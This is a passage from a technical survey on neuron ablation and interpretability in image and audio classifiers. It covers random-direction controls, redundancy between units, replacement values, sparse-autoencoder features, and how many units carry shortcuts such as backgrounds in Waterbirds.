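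The method of suppression complicates the comparison with ablation. AlKhamissi and colleagues did not set the units to zero. They computed the difference between the units' average output on faces and their average output on everything else, and subtracted a multiple of that difference on every input:

$$a'(x) = a(x) - k\,(\bar a_{\text{faces}} - \bar a_{\text{others}}), \qquad k > 0$$

This shifts every image's activations by the same amount, so $a'(x)$ keeps the differences between images that a later layer needs to tell a face from a chair. Zeroing a unit removes those differences and also shifts the next layer's bias. This suppression causes only the shift, at least until a later nonlinearity reduces the differences. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the face units are necessary for face perception, but the experiment more directly shows that shifting these units' activations can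 stop the model from reporting a face.

Steering 15% of the face-selective units toward their average response to faces, instead of removing them, made the model classify nearly every input as a face. Steering the body, scene and object units in the same way had much weaker effects. This is good evidence that the face units influence the model's output in the direction their label suggests, although the steering may be stronger than any effect an ordinary image has on these units.

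### Neurons for musical genres and emotions

A label can pick out units that affect the output without predicting which classes will change, or in which direction. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, the researchers selected neurons in an audio transformer by how often they fired on clips of each class. If $P_c$ is the share of clips in class $c$ on which a neuron gives a positive output, they computed

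$$H = -\sum_c \tilde P_c \log \tilde P_c, \qquad \tilde P_c = \frac{P_c}{\sum_{c'} P_{c'}}$$

The entropy of a neuron's firing across classes is low when the neuron fires mainly for a few of them. A neuron that fires on 80% of classical and jazz clips and on 5% of clips in each of eight other genres has an entropy of 1.47 (using natural logarithms), compared with 2.30 for one that fires equally often on all ten. The researchers discarded rarely active neurons, kept those with entropy in the lowest 1%, and assigned them to the classes on which they fired most often.

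Of the model's 36,864 neurons, 26 belonged to both classical and jazz. The intact model classified every classical and jazz clip correctly. The researchers report that setting these 26 neurons to zero improved performance on country and pop. They suggest that the model had relied too heavily on these neurons and misclassified some clips as a result. Zeroing 26 random neurons had no effect on performance.

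The results on emotional speech matched the labels better. Another 22 neurons belonged to both anger and happiness, and zeroing them worsened recognition of those two emotions while changing the others only slightly. Anger and happiness are both excited states, so the neurons may respond to arousal in the voice, in which case neither emotion's name is the right label.

In both cases the selected neurons had more effect than random ones. But someone who knew only the labels would probably have predicted losses for classical and jazz, and would have missed the gains for country and pop. Removing evidence for one class makes a classifier more likely to choose another, so removing a unit can have its largest effect on classes that the unit hardly responds to.

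### Restoring neurons that respond to noise

The clearest failure of selecting units by their response comes from radar images, which contain a grainy noise called speckle. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, studied a vision transformer trained to reconstruct the hidden parts of such images. Speckle makes the reconstructions worse. They ran the model on artificial scenes with and without speckle, then repeated the noisy run with chosen neurons restored to their outputs from the clean run. They measured quality as the correlation between the reconstructed and true pixels, and recovery as the share of the lost quality that restoring the neurons regained.

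Thirty-six neurons consistently responded more to speckle than to similar patterns. Restoring them made the reconstructions very slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5%.

They also ranked neurons by an estimate of their effect on the result. For neuron $i$, let $a_i^{C}$ be its output on the clean scene, $a_i^{S}$ its output on the speckled one, and $r$ the quality of the reconstruction. Summing over the patches $t$ of the image, the score is

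$$s_i = \sum_t \left(a_{it}^{C} - a_{it}^{S}\right)\frac{\partial r}{\partial a_{it}^{S}}$$

A neuron scores highly if speckle changes its output and the reconstruction is sensitive to that change. Singh and Krishna restored the 64 highest-scoring neurons in the model's first block, which recovered 44.1% of the lost quality on new scenes. When they repeated this while holding the 36 speckle-selective neurons at their noisy values, 96.5% of the gain remained.

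The two sets differ in location as well as selection rule. Of the 36 selective neurons, 33 lie in later blocks, where restoration works less well. Singh and Krishna therefore also compared the rules within the later blocks, using equal numbers of neurons. Selection by estimated effect recovered 18.8%, while selection by response to speckle recovered −3.1%.

A cruder measure of response did fairly well. Singh and Krishna ranked the neurons of the first block by how much adding speckle changed their output, whether or not other patterns changed it too. The top 64 on this measure recovered 29.1%, compared with 44.7% for the effect-based ranking on the same scenes and at most 5.1% for random sets. The problem was therefore choosing neurons that respond *only* to speckle. Most of those neurons followed the skewed distribution of brightness values that speckle produces, which has little to do with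 the scene's content.

For scene classifiers, this is more a warning than a counterexample, because a snow detector could plainly help to recognize a ski resort, whereas a neuron that detects noise has no obvious use in reconstructing the scene beneath it. But it would also have seemed reasonable to infer that speckle does its harm in the neurons that respond selectively to it, and that inference was wrong.

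### A label-first test for ski resorts

These experiments suggest that a concept label predicts fairly well what kind of effect a unit has, if any, but predicts the size of that effect less reliably. Tree units affect trees, and face units affect things with faces. In AlexNet, though, how well a unit matched its concept was less closely related to class damage than its class selectivity was, and in the generator, the best-labeled units had less influence than those chosen by effect. How strongly a unit responds to a class also seems more informative than the name of what it detects.

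A decisive test in a scene classifier would use the labels to predict which classes will lose accuracy. For the concept "snow" in conv5_3 of VGG-16, the experimenter would list every unit whose best match is snow and rank the 365 classes by how much snow the segmentation network finds in their training photographs, all before removing any units. The experimenter would then remove all the snow units together and measure recall for every class on new photographs. If the labels describe what the units do for the network, the drops in recall should follow the ranking, with large drops for ski resorts and other snowy places and almost none for bedrooms.

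The most important control is a second set of the same size, made up of units with other labels that respond just as strongly to photographs of ski resorts. Any unit that responds strongly to a class is likely to matter for recognizing it, whatever the unit detects. If removing this second set lowered accuracy on ski resorts just as much, knowing that a unit is labeled "snow" would add nothing to knowing how strongly it responds to the class. A third set, made up of the units whose removal lowers accuracy on ski resorts the most on the training photographs, would show how much of the possible loss the snow units account for.

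The experimenter should also compare photographs within the class. Some ski resort photographs show deep snow, while others show a lodge interior or a bare slope in summer. If the removed units detect snow, most of the accuracy loss should be on the snowy photographs. We would not expect this difference if the units respond to ski resorts in general. The 100 validation photographs per class are too few to split this way, so this comparison would need new images.

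A result for snow alone might not hold for other concepts. The detectors in conv5_3 cover 93 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, and the same procedure could be run on all of them. For each concept, it would give the correlation between the predicted and actual losses, and the size of those losses. A high correlation with small losses would mean that the labels are accurate but other units supply much of the same evidence. Large losses in classes where the concept is rare would mean that the units do something their labels don't describe.

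## How concentrated class evidence is across layers, training methods and architectures

Most of the support for the claim that a class depends on a few units comes from the last convolutional layer of two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-16. Other layers, or networks trained differently, might spread the evidence for a class over many more units. A network might also hold several copies of that evidence, so removing any one unit would do little harm even if the class needs only a few units.

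### Random directions as a control

At each position in the image, a layer with 256 units outputs 256 numbers. We can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit, so ablating a unit removes all variation along its axis. Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether removing any other direction in this space would damage single classes as much as removing a unit's axis.

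They rotated the layer's activations at random, set one coordinate of the rotated activations to zero, rotated everything back, and let the later layers run as usual. Without the zeroing, the two rotations cancel out and the network's answers stay the same. Let $a$ be the list of unit outputs, $Q$ the rotation, $q_k$ its $k$-th row (a direction of length 1), and $e_k$ the list with 1 in place $k$ and 0 elsewhere. The later layers then receive

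$$a' = Q^{\top}\left(Qa - (q_k \cdot a)\,e_k\right) = a - (q_k \cdot a)\,q_k$$

Suppose a layer has two units with outputs (3, 1). Ablating the first unit gives (0, 1), while removing the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ subtracts 2 from both outputs and gives (1, −1). In a layer of 256 units, the squared weight of a random direction on any one unit averages 1/256, so removing that direction would leave a bed detector with nearly all of its signal.

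The total evidence for a class is the same whichever axes we use. Suppose that the layer feeds directly into the class scores and that $v$ is the list of weights for "bedroom". Leaving out the bias, the score is

$$v \cdot a = \sum_u v_u a_u = \sum_k (v \cdot q_k)(q_k \cdot a)$$

The first sum adds the contributions of the units, and the second adds those of the random directions. The control therefore tests how unevenly the evidence is spread across the axes. If a few units contribute most of the bedroom score, ablating one of them should lower accuracy on bedrooms more than removing a random direction, because the score is spread more evenly across random directions.

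Zhou and colleagues ran the control in conv5 of AlexNet and in layer4 of ResNet-18, the last of its four main blocks, using as many random directions as units. For each removal, they recorded the accuracy drop in the worst-affected class, then sorted the drops from largest to smallest. In both networks, removing units reduced accuracy on single classes more than removing random directions did. Overall accuracy also fell slightly more when they removed units, but they had to magnify that plot a thousandfold to show the gap. They published the results as curves and did not give numbers for either gap.

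This rules out the explanation that removing any part of the layer's activity would greatly reduce accuracy on some class. However, the control covers only the last convolutional stage of each network, and a direction chosen for its effect on a class might still affect that class more than any single unit does.

### Batch normalization and dropout

Batch normalization keeps each unit's outputs on a similar scale during training by subtracting the unit's mean over the current batch of images, dividing by the standard deviation, and then applying a learned scale and shift. When Zhou and colleagues added it to all five convolutional layers of their AlexNet trained on Places, the network was about as accurate as before, but removing a unit did less damage to the worst-affected class. Some concentration remains with batch normalization, since ResNet-18, which uses it throughout, still showed a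 gap between units and random directions.

Morcos and colleagues report in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that batch normalization made their networks less selective and more robust to removals. In their CIFAR-10 networks, it also raised the mutual information between a feature map and the class. The units had become more informative about classes in general and less specialized in one.

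Amjad and colleagues got a different result for selectivity than Morcos and colleagues in fully connected networks trained with both batch normalization and dropout. In the deeper layers of their CIFAR-10 network, more neurons were active, and the neurons scored higher on mutual information and selectivity. Removing random neurons harmed the networks less, and removing the highest-scoring neurons had little effect. Amjad and colleagues suggest that combining the two methods makes the deeper layers more redundant. The results may differ because of the selectivity measure, the architecture or the added dropout.

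If removing a unit causes a smaller drop in accuracy on a class, the network may need many units to recognize the class, or several units may each carry most of the evidence, so that any one of them is enough. Removing one unit at a time can't distinguish these cases. Keeping a small set of units and removing the rest can, because a small set is enough only in the second case.

The same ambiguity affects dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. The baseline AlexNet had dropout only in its first two fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues added it to conv5, switching off half of the channels for each training batch. Overall accuracy fell by 2%. The maximum class accuracy drop became much smaller for every unit in conv5, and far fewer units there matched a concept. The class accuracy drops grew in conv4, the layer below. Zhou and colleagues conclude that dropout scattered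 the class information across conv5 and that conv4 compensated.

Dropout may lead a network to duplicate class evidence rather than spread it across different units. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others. If a detector has $m$ copies and each is off half the time, all are off at once with probability $2^{-m}$, which is 50% for one copy, 6% for four and under 1% for seven. A few copies would be enough to flatten the curve that Zhou and colleagues plotted, since they removed only one unit at a time.

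To test the idea, Morcos and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Removing units did little harm until the share removed reached the dropout rate. Beyond that, networks that had memorized shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels, so dropout had protected the memorizing networks only up to the rate used in training. A comparable test of AlexNet would remove more than half of conv5, or remove units greedily for one class, as in the earlier experiments without channel dropout.

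### Units that can replace each other

Two units can mask each other's importance even if they detect different things. Suppose the score for "ski resort" is twice the output of a snow unit plus twice the output of a mountain unit. Both units output 1 on every photograph of a ski resort, and the strongest rival class always scores 1.5.

| Units removed | "Ski resort" score | Rival score | Ski resorts recognized |
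|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Snow | 2 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Mountain | 2 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Both | 0 | 1.5 | 0% |

Each single removal lowers the score by half without changing the answer. An experimenter who counts only wrong answers would conclude that neither unit matters, although the network has no other evidence for the class. A way to detect this is to compare the damage from removing the pair, $D_{12}$, with the two single drops:

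$$I = D_{12} - (D_1 + D_2)$$

Here $I$ is 100 points. It would be zero if the two losses were additive, and negative if the network needed both units, because removing the second after the first would do no further harm.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed pairs of units from a small fully connected network that recognized handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. The network's first hidden layer had 20 units, so each unit made up 5% of the layer, a larger share than the 20 units Bau and colleagues removed from VGG-16.

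The effect of removing a single unit varied widely across the 20 units. The most damaging removal lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and accuracy on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points each. Another lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, with most of the loss on the digit 1. Removing any one of four other units barely changed accuracy.

More than half of the sixes were classified correctly after removing either of these two damaging units alone, but incorrectly after removing both. Removing pairs could also produce larger gains. Recognition of fives improved by 3.14 points without unit 5 and by 0.45 points without unit 10, but by 5.16 points without both. Meyes and colleagues write that removing a pair does more harm than the sum of the single removals. They illustrate this with selected pairs and give no count across the 190 possible pairs, so it is unclear how often it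 happens.

They trained 20 more networks from different random starting weights. For each digit, they measured how much the damage varied depending on which unit was removed. A large variation means that a few units matter a lot to that digit while the rest matter little. The variation was typically larger for the digits 1 and 4 than for 2, but not in every network. The concentration of evidence can therefore depend on the class and the random starting weights, even when the architecture and training data are the same.

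With larger groups of interchangeable units, the number of units that "carry" a class depends on the test. Suppose a class has 12 such units and the network needs any four of them. Keeping four is enough, but an experimenter has to remove nine to destroy the class. There are 495 sets of four that would be enough, and 220 sets of nine whose removal would destroy the class. Removing any one unit has no effect, so a ranking based on single removals would put the 12 units in an arbitrary order, mixed with units that play no role.

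Neighbouring layers can differ greatly in redundancy, as Amjad and colleagues' results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 show. In the fourth hidden layer, which has 500 neurons, they had to remove about 250 of the neurons with the highest information scores before the network could no longer classify images, yet 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. In the third hidden layer, only about 70 neurons seemed to be active. Removing them disabled the network, and keeping only them had almost no effect on accuracy. These figures are for all ten classes together.

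In VGG-16, removing 20 units made accuracy on the class collapse, which shows that the other 492 could not replace them without retraining. Removing a different set that overlaps with those 20 might cause the same collapse, and so might removing only some of the 20. Searching for several sets whose removal is sufficient, and listing the units that appear in all of them, would separate the units the class needs from those included only because of how the units were ranked.

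### Layers of VGG-19

Meyes and colleagues also compared the layers of VGG-19, trained on ImageNet with batch normalization. They removed groups of filters with similar weights, starting a group from each filter in turn, with groups ranging from 1% to 25% of a layer. Removing similar filters together should reveal some of the redundancy missed by removing them one at a time.

Two layers had much larger average losses than the others. Meyes and colleagues number them 33 and 46, apparently counting every operation in the network. In a common implementation, these are the 11th and 15th of the 16 convolutional layers. Losses in the layers around them did not follow a steady trend with depth. In layer 40, the 13th convolutional layer, removing 25% of the filters did little more damage than removing 10%, whereas in the earlier layers 7, 17 and 20 it did much more. Meyes and colleagues suggest that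 other filters, in the same layer or elsewhere, duplicate the features in layer 40.

Some classes departed from this average pattern. One of the five classes that Meyes and colleagues plotted lost much more accuracy than average when they removed filters from layers 7 and 20, but less than average when they removed filters from layer 33. So a layer that matters little to the network as a whole can matter a lot to one class. We can't tell from this experiment how few filters a class needs, because they grouped the filters by similarity and didn't look for the ones that mattered most to each class.

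### Zero or the mean

The value that replaces a unit's output also affects how important the unit appears. If the output $a$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then fixing it at $c$ changes it by an average squared amount of

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-c)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2$$

The mean minimizes this quantity, while zero gives a value $\mu^2$ above the minimum. Two hypothetical units show how much the choice can matter.

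| Unit's output | Average squared change, fixed at the mean | Average squared change, fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on 5% of images, 0 on the rest | 4.75 | 5 |
| Evenly spread between 4 and 6 | 0.33 | 25.33 |

The second unit's output varies little between images, yet setting it to zero causes by far the largest disturbance in the table. Zeroing can therefore exaggerate the importance of unselective units. This could partly explain the weak relationship between selectivity and damage, since Morcos and colleagues set units to zero in those tests.

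However, the smallest average change is not always the least harmful. Fixing the first unit at zero changes nothing on the 95% of images where its output was already zero, while fixing it at its mean raises its output to 0.5 on all those images. These small errors can add up when an experimenter removes hundreds of units. That may be why Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their mean did more damage than fixing them at zero in their CIFAR-10 networks, where they removed many feature maps in succession.

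Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce that result in general. In networks trained with dropout, replacing a removed unit's output with zero did less harm than replacing it with the mean, particularly in the second layer. In other networks the mean sometimes did less harm, and the order of removal also mattered. The class results for AlexNet and VGG-16 used zero, while those for Inception-v3 used the mean, so comparing them mixes the effect of the architecture with that of the replacement value. Testing both values in the same network would separate the two effects.

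### Retraining after the removal

Retraining a network after an ablation tests whether the remaining units can learn to replace the missing ones. Meyes and colleagues removed 25% of the filters in layer 33 or 46 of VGG-19, the two most sensitive layers, then froze the layers before the damaged one and trained the rest. After one pass through the training data, top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's five best guesses) was within one point of its original level. They repeated the removal and retraining until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and accuracy still recovered to within four points. The network could therefore learn to do without most of the filters in these layers, although it depended on them before retraining.

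*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (July 2026) reports damage that retraining could not repair. It uses "neuron" to mean a single weight, or one connection, so it does not test the removal of whole units. The researchers sorted the weights of LeNet-5 (a small early network), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 by absolute value and divided them into ten equal bands. They set one band to zero and kept it there while they retrained the other weights for 20 epochs.

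Removing the top 10% of weights left both ResNets near 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level, and they did not recover. They did recover from the removal of any other band. Within the top 10%, the permanent damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The paper's abstract reports that removing the top 10% leaves accuracy 10–20% below baseline, which is inconsistent with the ResNets' fall to chance.

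Batch normalization could explain the collapse. The paper defines the ranked weights as filter weights, but if the ranking also included batch normalization's learned scaling factors, most of these would rank near the top because they are usually much larger than filter weights. ResNet-50 has about 26,600 scaling factors, or 0.1% of its roughly 23.5 million parameters. Holding them all at zero would stop any information about the image from reaching the output, and retraining could not help. LeNet-5, whose original design has no batch normalization, stayed above chance. Until someone checks the ranking, the result is weak evidence that a few filter weights are irreplaceable. It also doesn't show whether the damage is concentrated in single classes, since the paper reports only overall accuracy.

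### Vision transformers and models that describe images

Recent work on transformers also finds small groups of units with large effects, but much of it measures something other than accuracy on each class. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) searches a network for connected nodes that together represent a concept. Removing these circuits from transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random nodes lowered it by 0.81 points. The paper measured the drop in the raw class score for convolutional networks, but used accuracy for transformers because layer normalization rescales their activations and can hide a change in the score even when the answer changes. The gap shows that the circuits matter, but a single accuracy figure cannot show whether accuracy fell much more on some classes than on others.

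*ReMem* (2025) reports that in ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, neurons in the top blocks respond to features that strongly predict the class. It suggests that single neurons or small groups act as experts, divided largely by class. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces paths of influential neurons through several vision transformers and examines how the paths cluster by image class. It also prunes all neurons outside the paths, a design similar to keeping 20 units of VGG-16 and removing the rest.

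Other results suggest that recognizing a class involves far more of the network in a transformer. Zhang's class circuits in DeiT-III averaged about 11,000 nodes, compared with the 20 units in VGG-16, but the circuits span the whole network and the 20 units came from one layer.

How many units an experimenter has to remove can also depend on where they are in the model. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) tested InstructBLIP, a model that writes text about images. In InstructBLIP, a small module called the Q-Former condenses the vision encoder's output and passes it to a language model. For images of dogs, the researchers silenced neurons in either the encoder or the Q-Former, then used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to score how well the text still matched the image.

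| Part of InstructBLIP | Neurons silenced | Share of the part | Match between text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | 70 of 9,216 | 0.76% | 31.44 → 21.90 |
| Vision encoder | 20,000 of 239,616 | 8.35% | 31.44 → 21.79 |

The loss was almost the same in the encoder as in the Q-Former, but it took nearly 300 times as many neurons. Across the objects tested, the share of neurons removed was between 0.33% and 1.63% in the Q-Former and between 8% and 26% in the encoder. This is likely because information from the encoder has to pass through the much smaller Q-Former to reach the language model. The score is based on generated text, so it does not show how many dogs the model would still have recognized in a classification test.

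### Sparse-autoencoder features

Much recent work removes the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of units. This can reveal evidence that a model stores in combinations of units, but the autoencoder is a second trained network, and its features may depend on how it was trained. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested for this dependence in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starts, paired each feature with the most similar one in another autoencoder, and removed the two separately.

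If $\delta$ is the change in the encoder's output from removing the first feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

with both sums taken over the test images. Li counted a pair as matching in effect if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, so that the difference between the two changes was no more than half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the encoder, layer and number of features. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions. The features therefore capture something real about the encoder, but the effect of removing one often depends on the training run that produced it.

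One feature can also split into several in another autoencoder, so the information may still be there when a match fails. A claim such as "this class depends on five features" therefore needs checking in more than one autoencoder. Li measured changes in the encoder's output, which may not alter the answer for any class.

The random-direction control is useful here too, because a feature's effect is hard to interpret without a random feature's effect for comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the images that activated features in trained and random autoencoders on CLIP. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 represented clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and the difference from random features was not always sharp. In a language model, an autoencoder with its output directions frozen at random values scored 0.56 on a test of causal editing,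 compared with 0.72 for a fully trained one.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) compares removing selected features with removing random ones, and repeats the ablation in each of 12 layers. With one type of autoencoder, removing selected features changed worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds most in layer 5 and hardly at all in the first and last layers. Removing random features from layer 5 left worst-group accuracy unchanged. The effect of ablation depends on the layer in CLIP too, although this experiment measured accuracy on groups within a class, not on whole classes.

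### Repeating the 20-unit experiment

A brief search found no repeat of the 20-unit experiment on a current scene model. The closest recent work, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), studies a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. It learns directions in the network's activation space, names them with network dissection, and scores how sensitive classes such as "corridor" and "waiting room" are to each. Several directions can get the same name, so a class that is sensitive to one named concept may use more than one direction. A class can also be sensitive to a direction without depending on it, because other directions may supply enough evidence when that one is removed.

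The original experiment would transfer easily to the end of ResNet-18's last block, which has 512 channels, as conv5_3 does. All the information about the image that reaches the classifier passes through those channels. Inside a vision transformer, the result of keeping only 20 units would be harder to interpret. Each block adds its output to a running sum that includes the output of earlier blocks, so information can bypass the removed units. If accuracy on the class stayed high, the 20 remaining units might be responsible, or the evidence might have bypassed them too. A control that removes all the units of that block, including those 20, would show how much accuracy remains without any of them.

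## How many units carry a shortcut

Bau and colleagues picked 20 units for "ski resort" because removing them lowered accuracy on that class. The drop shows that the network used whatever the units detect, but not that what they detect is good evidence for the class. Beds are good evidence of a bedroom in almost any set of photographs. But one of the Inception-v3 filters that matter most to "dumbbell" responds to people with visible arms, which is a shortcut because a dumbbell can appear without a person. Removing either kind of unit lowers accuracy on the class, so an experimenter can't count shortcut units by looking for classes whose accuracy collapses.

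### A test with four groups

The Waterbirds dataset can be used to tell the two cases apart because some of its birds are on the wrong background. The background helps the network on the common groups (landbirds on land, waterbirds on water) and misleads it on the rare groups (landbirds on water, waterbirds on land). Removing units that carry the background shortcut should therefore lower accuracy on the common groups and raise it on the rare ones, while removing units that detect the birds themselves should lower accuracy on all four.

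An invented model shows how large these effects could be. The network classifies an image correctly if a total is above zero. The bird adds 1.25 to the total. The background adds 0.75 if it is the usual one for that bird and subtracts 0.75 if it isn't. Everything else in the image adds a random number from a standard normal distribution. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of that distribution below $x$, the accuracies are

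$$\text{common groups: } \Phi(1.25 + 0.75) = 97.7\%, \qquad \text{rare groups: } \Phi(1.25 - 0.75) = 69.1\%$$

The table compares this network with three altered versions. All the figures are invented.

| | Intact | All background evidence removed | Half the bird evidence removed | Shift of 0.5 toward "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98% | 89% | 92% | 93% |
| Landbirds on water | 69% | 89% | 45% | 50% |
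| Waterbirds on land | 69% | 89% | 45% | 84% |
| Waterbirds on water | 98% | 89% | 92% | 99% |
| All landbirds, if 95% are on land | 96% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| All waterbirds, if 95% are on water | 96% | 89% | 89% | 99% |

With the same mix of backgrounds as in training, removing the background evidence lowers class accuracy from 96% to 89%, and so does removing half the bird evidence. Only accuracy on the rare groups distinguishes the two cases, rising by 20 points when the background evidence is removed and falling by 24 when half the bird evidence is removed.

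The last column covers the shift that fixing a unit at a constant can cause in later layers, even if the unit carried no information about backgrounds. In the example, a shift toward "waterbird" raises accuracy on waterbirds on land by 15 points and lowers it on landbirds on water by 19. An experimenter who looked only at waterbirds on land would think the shortcut was gone. A set of units should count as carrying the shortcut only if removing those units raises accuracy on both rare groups.

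The experimenter should also measure these changes on test images, because the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, whereas the test set has 642. With 56 images, each one changes the group's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Removing randomly chosen sets of the same number of units would show how much any removal disturbs the rare groups, which are closer to the decision boundary.

### Channels that the rare groups depend on

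*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that set one to three channels of a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds to zero. The researchers chose the channels by the size of either their weights or the loss gradient, which measures how sensitive the network's errors are to small changes in those weights. Accuracy on the rare groups shifted by up to 11.96 points, and accuracy on the common groups by at most 2.15. They conclude that a few "critical neurons" strongly affect the rare groups and hardly affect the others.

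These figures are absolute values of the shifts in accuracy on the training images, so they could be gains or losses. You et al. don't say which rare group shifted by 11.96 points, but it was probably landbirds on water, because 22 of that group's 184 training images is 11.96%. In a closely related experiment, they replaced the weights of two channels chosen by gradient with very small random numbers instead of zeros. Accuracy fell by 11.80 points on landbirds on water and by 6.97 on waterbirds on land, which supports landbirds on water as the group and indicates that the 11.96-point shift was a loss.

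The channels with the largest weights are more useful for the four-group test because they are the same for every group. The gradient method ranks channels separately for each group, so its results for different groups can come from different channels. The table shows the signed changes in training accuracy after You and colleagues gave the channels with the largest weights small random values.

| Channels changed | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
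|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | −7.0 | −2.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | +0.9 | −2.8 | −3.4 | +0.1 |
| 3 | −2.6 | −10.0 | −3.5 | −0.4 |

Accuracy on the rare groups falls in every row. It should have risen if these channels had mainly carried the background shortcut. The pattern looks more like a loss of evidence about the birds, which also hurts the rare groups most in the invented example.

You et al. describe spurious features in a small set of neurons in their abstract, but they use their experiments to argue that the entire network memorizes the common groups, whereas only a few units memorize the rare ones. They propose that this is why the network does so much worse on the rare groups in new images. If they are right, the critical channels store exceptions to the shortcut, and the experiments don't locate the shortcut itself.

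The test images give this account some support. Zeroing up to three of the channels with the largest weights changed training accuracy on a rare group by as much as 10.72 points, but test accuracy by no more than 2.48. Removing general evidence about birds should have lowered both. You et al. don't report test figures for the channels chosen by gradient, which produced the 11.96-point shift in training accuracy. The intact network correctly classified 47.83% of landbirds on water in training and 35.68% in testing. If that shift was a loss, it lowered training accuracy to 35.87%, almost exactly the test level. We would expect this if the two channels held only the memorized part, though it could be a coincidence.

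Other results fit this account less well. Removing the five channels with the largest weights lowered training accuracy on landbirds on water by 20.72 points, to about 27%, well below the intact network's test accuracy. Losing only memorized images shouldn't lower it that far. The effect also doesn't grow steadily with the number of channels removed. For one, two, three, five and ten channels, the shifts for this group are 4.90, 3.07, 1.63, 20.72 and 20.01 points, so there is no clear cutoff for how many channels to count. You et al. don't report removing randomly chosen channels for comparison.

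They repeated the experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, with a classifier that decides whether a person's hair is blond. The person's sex is a shortcut because few of the blond people are men. Zeroing one channel changed training accuracy by 10.24 points on blond men, 4.85 on blond women, 2.64 on non-blond women and 0.26 on non-blond men, assuming the groups are listed in their usual order. The changes are given without signs, so we can't tell whether the channel stored exceptions or removing it made the network answer "blond" less often. In the second case, accuracy would fall on both blond groups and rise on the other two.

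You et al. also developed a training method that raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.0% to 80.9%. At the start of each epoch, they copy the network and prune the 0.01% of neurons with the largest weights or gradients from the copy. They then train the full network to match the copy's features while still learning the labels. The gain was 16.9 points when the network learned the labels with squared error, but 7.3 points with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The final network keeps all its channels, and any of its weights may have changed, so the gain doesn't show that the pruned neurons held the shortcut.

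### One edited weight

*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) edits even fewer, just one weight per class. On Waterbirds, Hakemi and colleagues copy a trained network and retrain only the copy's last layer to recognize the background instead of the bird. The copy identified the background with 92.85% accuracy. They then score each connection in that layer by how active it is for the background and how sensitive the loss is to it, favouring connections specific to a few classes, and edit the highest-scoring connection in the original network.

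The edit replaces the weight with a calculated value. If $w$ is the list of weights leading to one class score and $w_1$ is the chosen weight, the new value is

$$w_1' = -\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 - w_1^2 + 1}{w_1}$$

For the weights (2, 1, 1, 1), the squared length $\lVert w \rVert^2$ is 7, so the first weight changes from 2 to −(7 − 4 + 1)/2 = −2. The 1 in the formula appears because Hakemi and colleagues treat the class score as an extra coordinate with a weight of −1. The old and new lists, (2, 1, 1, 1, −1) and (−2, 1, 1, 1, −1), are orthogonal because their dot product is −4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. Without the extra coordinate, the first weight would have to be −1.5 for the lists to be orthogonal.

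The same four weights show why a single edit doesn't imply that only one unit carries the shortcut. Suppose a water background raises the output of each of the four units by 1, so all four carry the shortcut.

| First weight | Effect of a water background on the class score |
|---|---|
| Left at 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Set to 0, as in an ablation | 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Set to −2, by the formula | −2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 1 |
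| Set to −3 | −3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 0 |

Removing the first unit leaves three-fifths of the shortcut. Reversing the sign of its weight makes the unit counteract the other three, and a weight of −3 cancels the shortcut. This works for any number of carriers. If water raises the output of unit $j$ by $\alpha_j$, it changes the score by $\sum_j w_j \alpha_j$, and changing any single weight whose $\alpha_j$ isn't zero can bring that sum to zero.

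In a large network, the replacement can be far bigger than the original weight. Suppose that 2,047 of the 2,048 weights leading to a class score have a size of 0.03 and the chosen one is 0.1. The formula then gives about −28. Hakemi and colleagues usually apply only part of the change:

$$w_1^{\text{new}} = r\,w_1' + (1 - r)\,w_1$$

The best rate $r$ was 13% for Waterbirds and 65% for CelebA. Even at 13%, the weight in this example changes from 0.1 to about −3.6, reversing its sign and making it 36 times as large. An edit of that size can offset background evidence from hundreds of other units.

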